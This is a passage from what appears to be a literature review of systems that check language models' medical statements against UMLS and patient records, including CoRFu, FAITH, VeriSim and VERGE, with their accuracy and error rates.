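A concept check against the record, like ChatCT's, would pass the false statement about atenolol. A check against UMLS relations would pass the one about aluminium hydroxide, an antacid this patient doesn't take. That statement would be fine as general advice but wrong in a summary of the patient's treatment. Only the two checks together would accept the first statement and flag the other three.

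The model reads the relevant parts of the discharge summary and assigns each statement to one of the four types. Besides accuracy, Qu and Färber measure two kinds of missed error, in which the model wrongly labels a statement true and supported. The hallucinated support rate is the share of true but unsupported statements that get this label. The truth inversion rate is the share of false statements with both concepts in the record that get it.

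They fine-tuned 13 open models on the task, and accuracy ranged from 59.3% to 73.9%. The table shows three of them, followed by two other ways of training the smallest.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucinated support | Truth inversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.9% | 21.2% | 21.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 65.4% | 20.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 28.2% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with DPO | 65.6% | 32.7% | 27.9% |
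| Llama-3.1-8B with CoRFu | 76.8% | 18.2% | 0.0% |

The most accurate of the 13 models, Llama-3.3-70B, accepted about a fifth of the statements in each of the two risky groups. Mixtral was less accurate but made fewer of these errors.

GPT-4o and GPT-5, which were not trained on the task, had accuracies of 49.3% and 45.7%. Neither made any truth inversions, but neither correctly identified any false statements of either kind. Qu and Färber rightly interpret the lack of inversions as a sign of poor calibration rather than safety.

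The error rates are best treated as approximate, because some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The test has roughly equal numbers of the four types, so Llama-3.3-70B's two error rates would limit its F1 on true, supported statements to about 82.5, but the reported F1 is 86.7.

Qu and Färber's remedy is CoRFu (Counterfactual Risk-Aware Fine-tuning). As in ordinary DPO, each training pair has a margin S, which is positive when the model has learned to favour the better statement. When S is negative, CoRFu adds a penalty of 0.5 × S². The penalty is 0.5 for a margin of −1 and 2 for a margin of −2, so it is far larger for confident mistakes than for slight ones.

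The best version paired true, supported statements with true, unsupported ones. It removed all truth inversions, even though its training pairs contained no false statements. Training directly on the false statements whose concepts both appear in the record lowered the inversion rate only to 11.5%, and it is unclear why the indirect method worked better. CoRFu also lowered the F1 for true, supported statements from 83.6 to 73.2, probably because the model rejected more of them. If so, it missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms.

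Two medically trained annotators agreed on 194 of 200 sampled statements, so most of the labels are probably sound. But the same program generated the training and test statements, and a model may have learned how the program builds false ones. The results don't show how well CoRFu would detect errors in answers that a language model writes freely.

### FAITH: scoring claims by their paths through UMLS

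Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested UMLS relations as a way to check language models' medical answers. In their system, FAITH, GPT-4o breaks an answer into claims, each a triple of two concepts and the relation between them, and a program finds the shortest path between the two concepts in UMLS. A claim scores higher if the relations on the path are similar in meaning to the one it asserts, and lower if the path is long or passes through very general concepts. In the simplest case, a path with one concept in between scores half as much as a direct link, and a path with two scores a third as much. The answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

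If FAITH can't find a concept in UMLS, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the average. This prevents some false alarms, but an answer with one confirmed claim and nine unverifiable ones can still get a high score.

Twenty clinicians rated answers to 16 questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or the official key. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the clinicians' ratings, higher than that of any other metric in the comparison, including MEDCON. There were at most 48 answers, so a rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.5 to 0.8.

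The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each explanation they had rated below 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. FAITH flagged 59% of these claims. The clinicians had marked 65% of all the claims it flagged. Some of the other 35% may also have been wrong, because the clinicians marked only one claim per explanation.

Zhou and colleagues also used FAITH to decide which MedQA questions GPT-4o should decline to answer. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose more when they dropped the answers with the lowest FAITH scores than when they dropped the answers GPT-4o was least certain about. A rough score can be useful for this, but users get no answer to the dropped questions.

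*VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a biomedical knowledge graph to sort mistakes in diagnostic reasoning into three kinds: missing concepts, invalid relations, and turns towards concepts that can't lead to the right diagnosis. It builds its reference paths from the correct answer, so it helps developers study past mistakes but can't check a new case.

### Revising answers after an alarm

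An alarm can also prompt a model to rewrite its text. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated patients, who may be forgetful, anxious or confused but shouldn't invent symptoms. A language model splits each reply into claims, and a program retrieves the five closest UMLS entries for each claim, with details such as drug class. The language model then compares the claims with the patient's record. If it finds an invented claim, the simulator rewrites the reply, up to twice.

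In a held-out subset of the data, no claim that the verifier flagged as an invention reached the model playing the doctor, but this doesn't show how many inventions the verifier missed. When the patients' simulated communication problems rose from none to the second-highest level, a measure of how well their replies kept to the record fell from 99.6% to 93.3%. The language model is given the patient's whole record as well as the UMLS entries, so these results don't show how much UMLS contributes.

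The verifier can accept a drug if its class matches that of a drug the patient takes. This lets a simulated patient say "my blood pressure pill" without naming it. But it could also let a patient on warfarin claim to take heparin.

Checking against text instead of a vocabulary also produces false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier compared each claim with five short passages from European heart guidelines. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims it rejected were real errors, and two verifiers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.505). Most of the rejected claims changed a threshold or the scope of a recommendation, details that a set of CUIs would usually leave out.

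Revision still worked well. An audit found 284 real errors in the first drafts, but only 32 final answers (1.7%) contained one. Experts judged 95% of the accepted claims to be correct, so about one in 20 may have been a missed error. Frequent false alarms are easier to tolerate when each one triggers only an automatic rewrite, provided the rewrite doesn't spoil a correct claim. If a doctor had to review every alarm, half of the reviews would be spent on correct claims.

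*VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes, first checks whether the quoted evidence is in the note, then whether the claim is clinically valid for this patient. Before accepting that a symptom is absent, it also searches the note for the symptom's other names and checks whether any passage records that the patient has it. A vocabulary's synonyms are well suited to this search because a match only has to identify a passage to read, not decide whether the claim is true.
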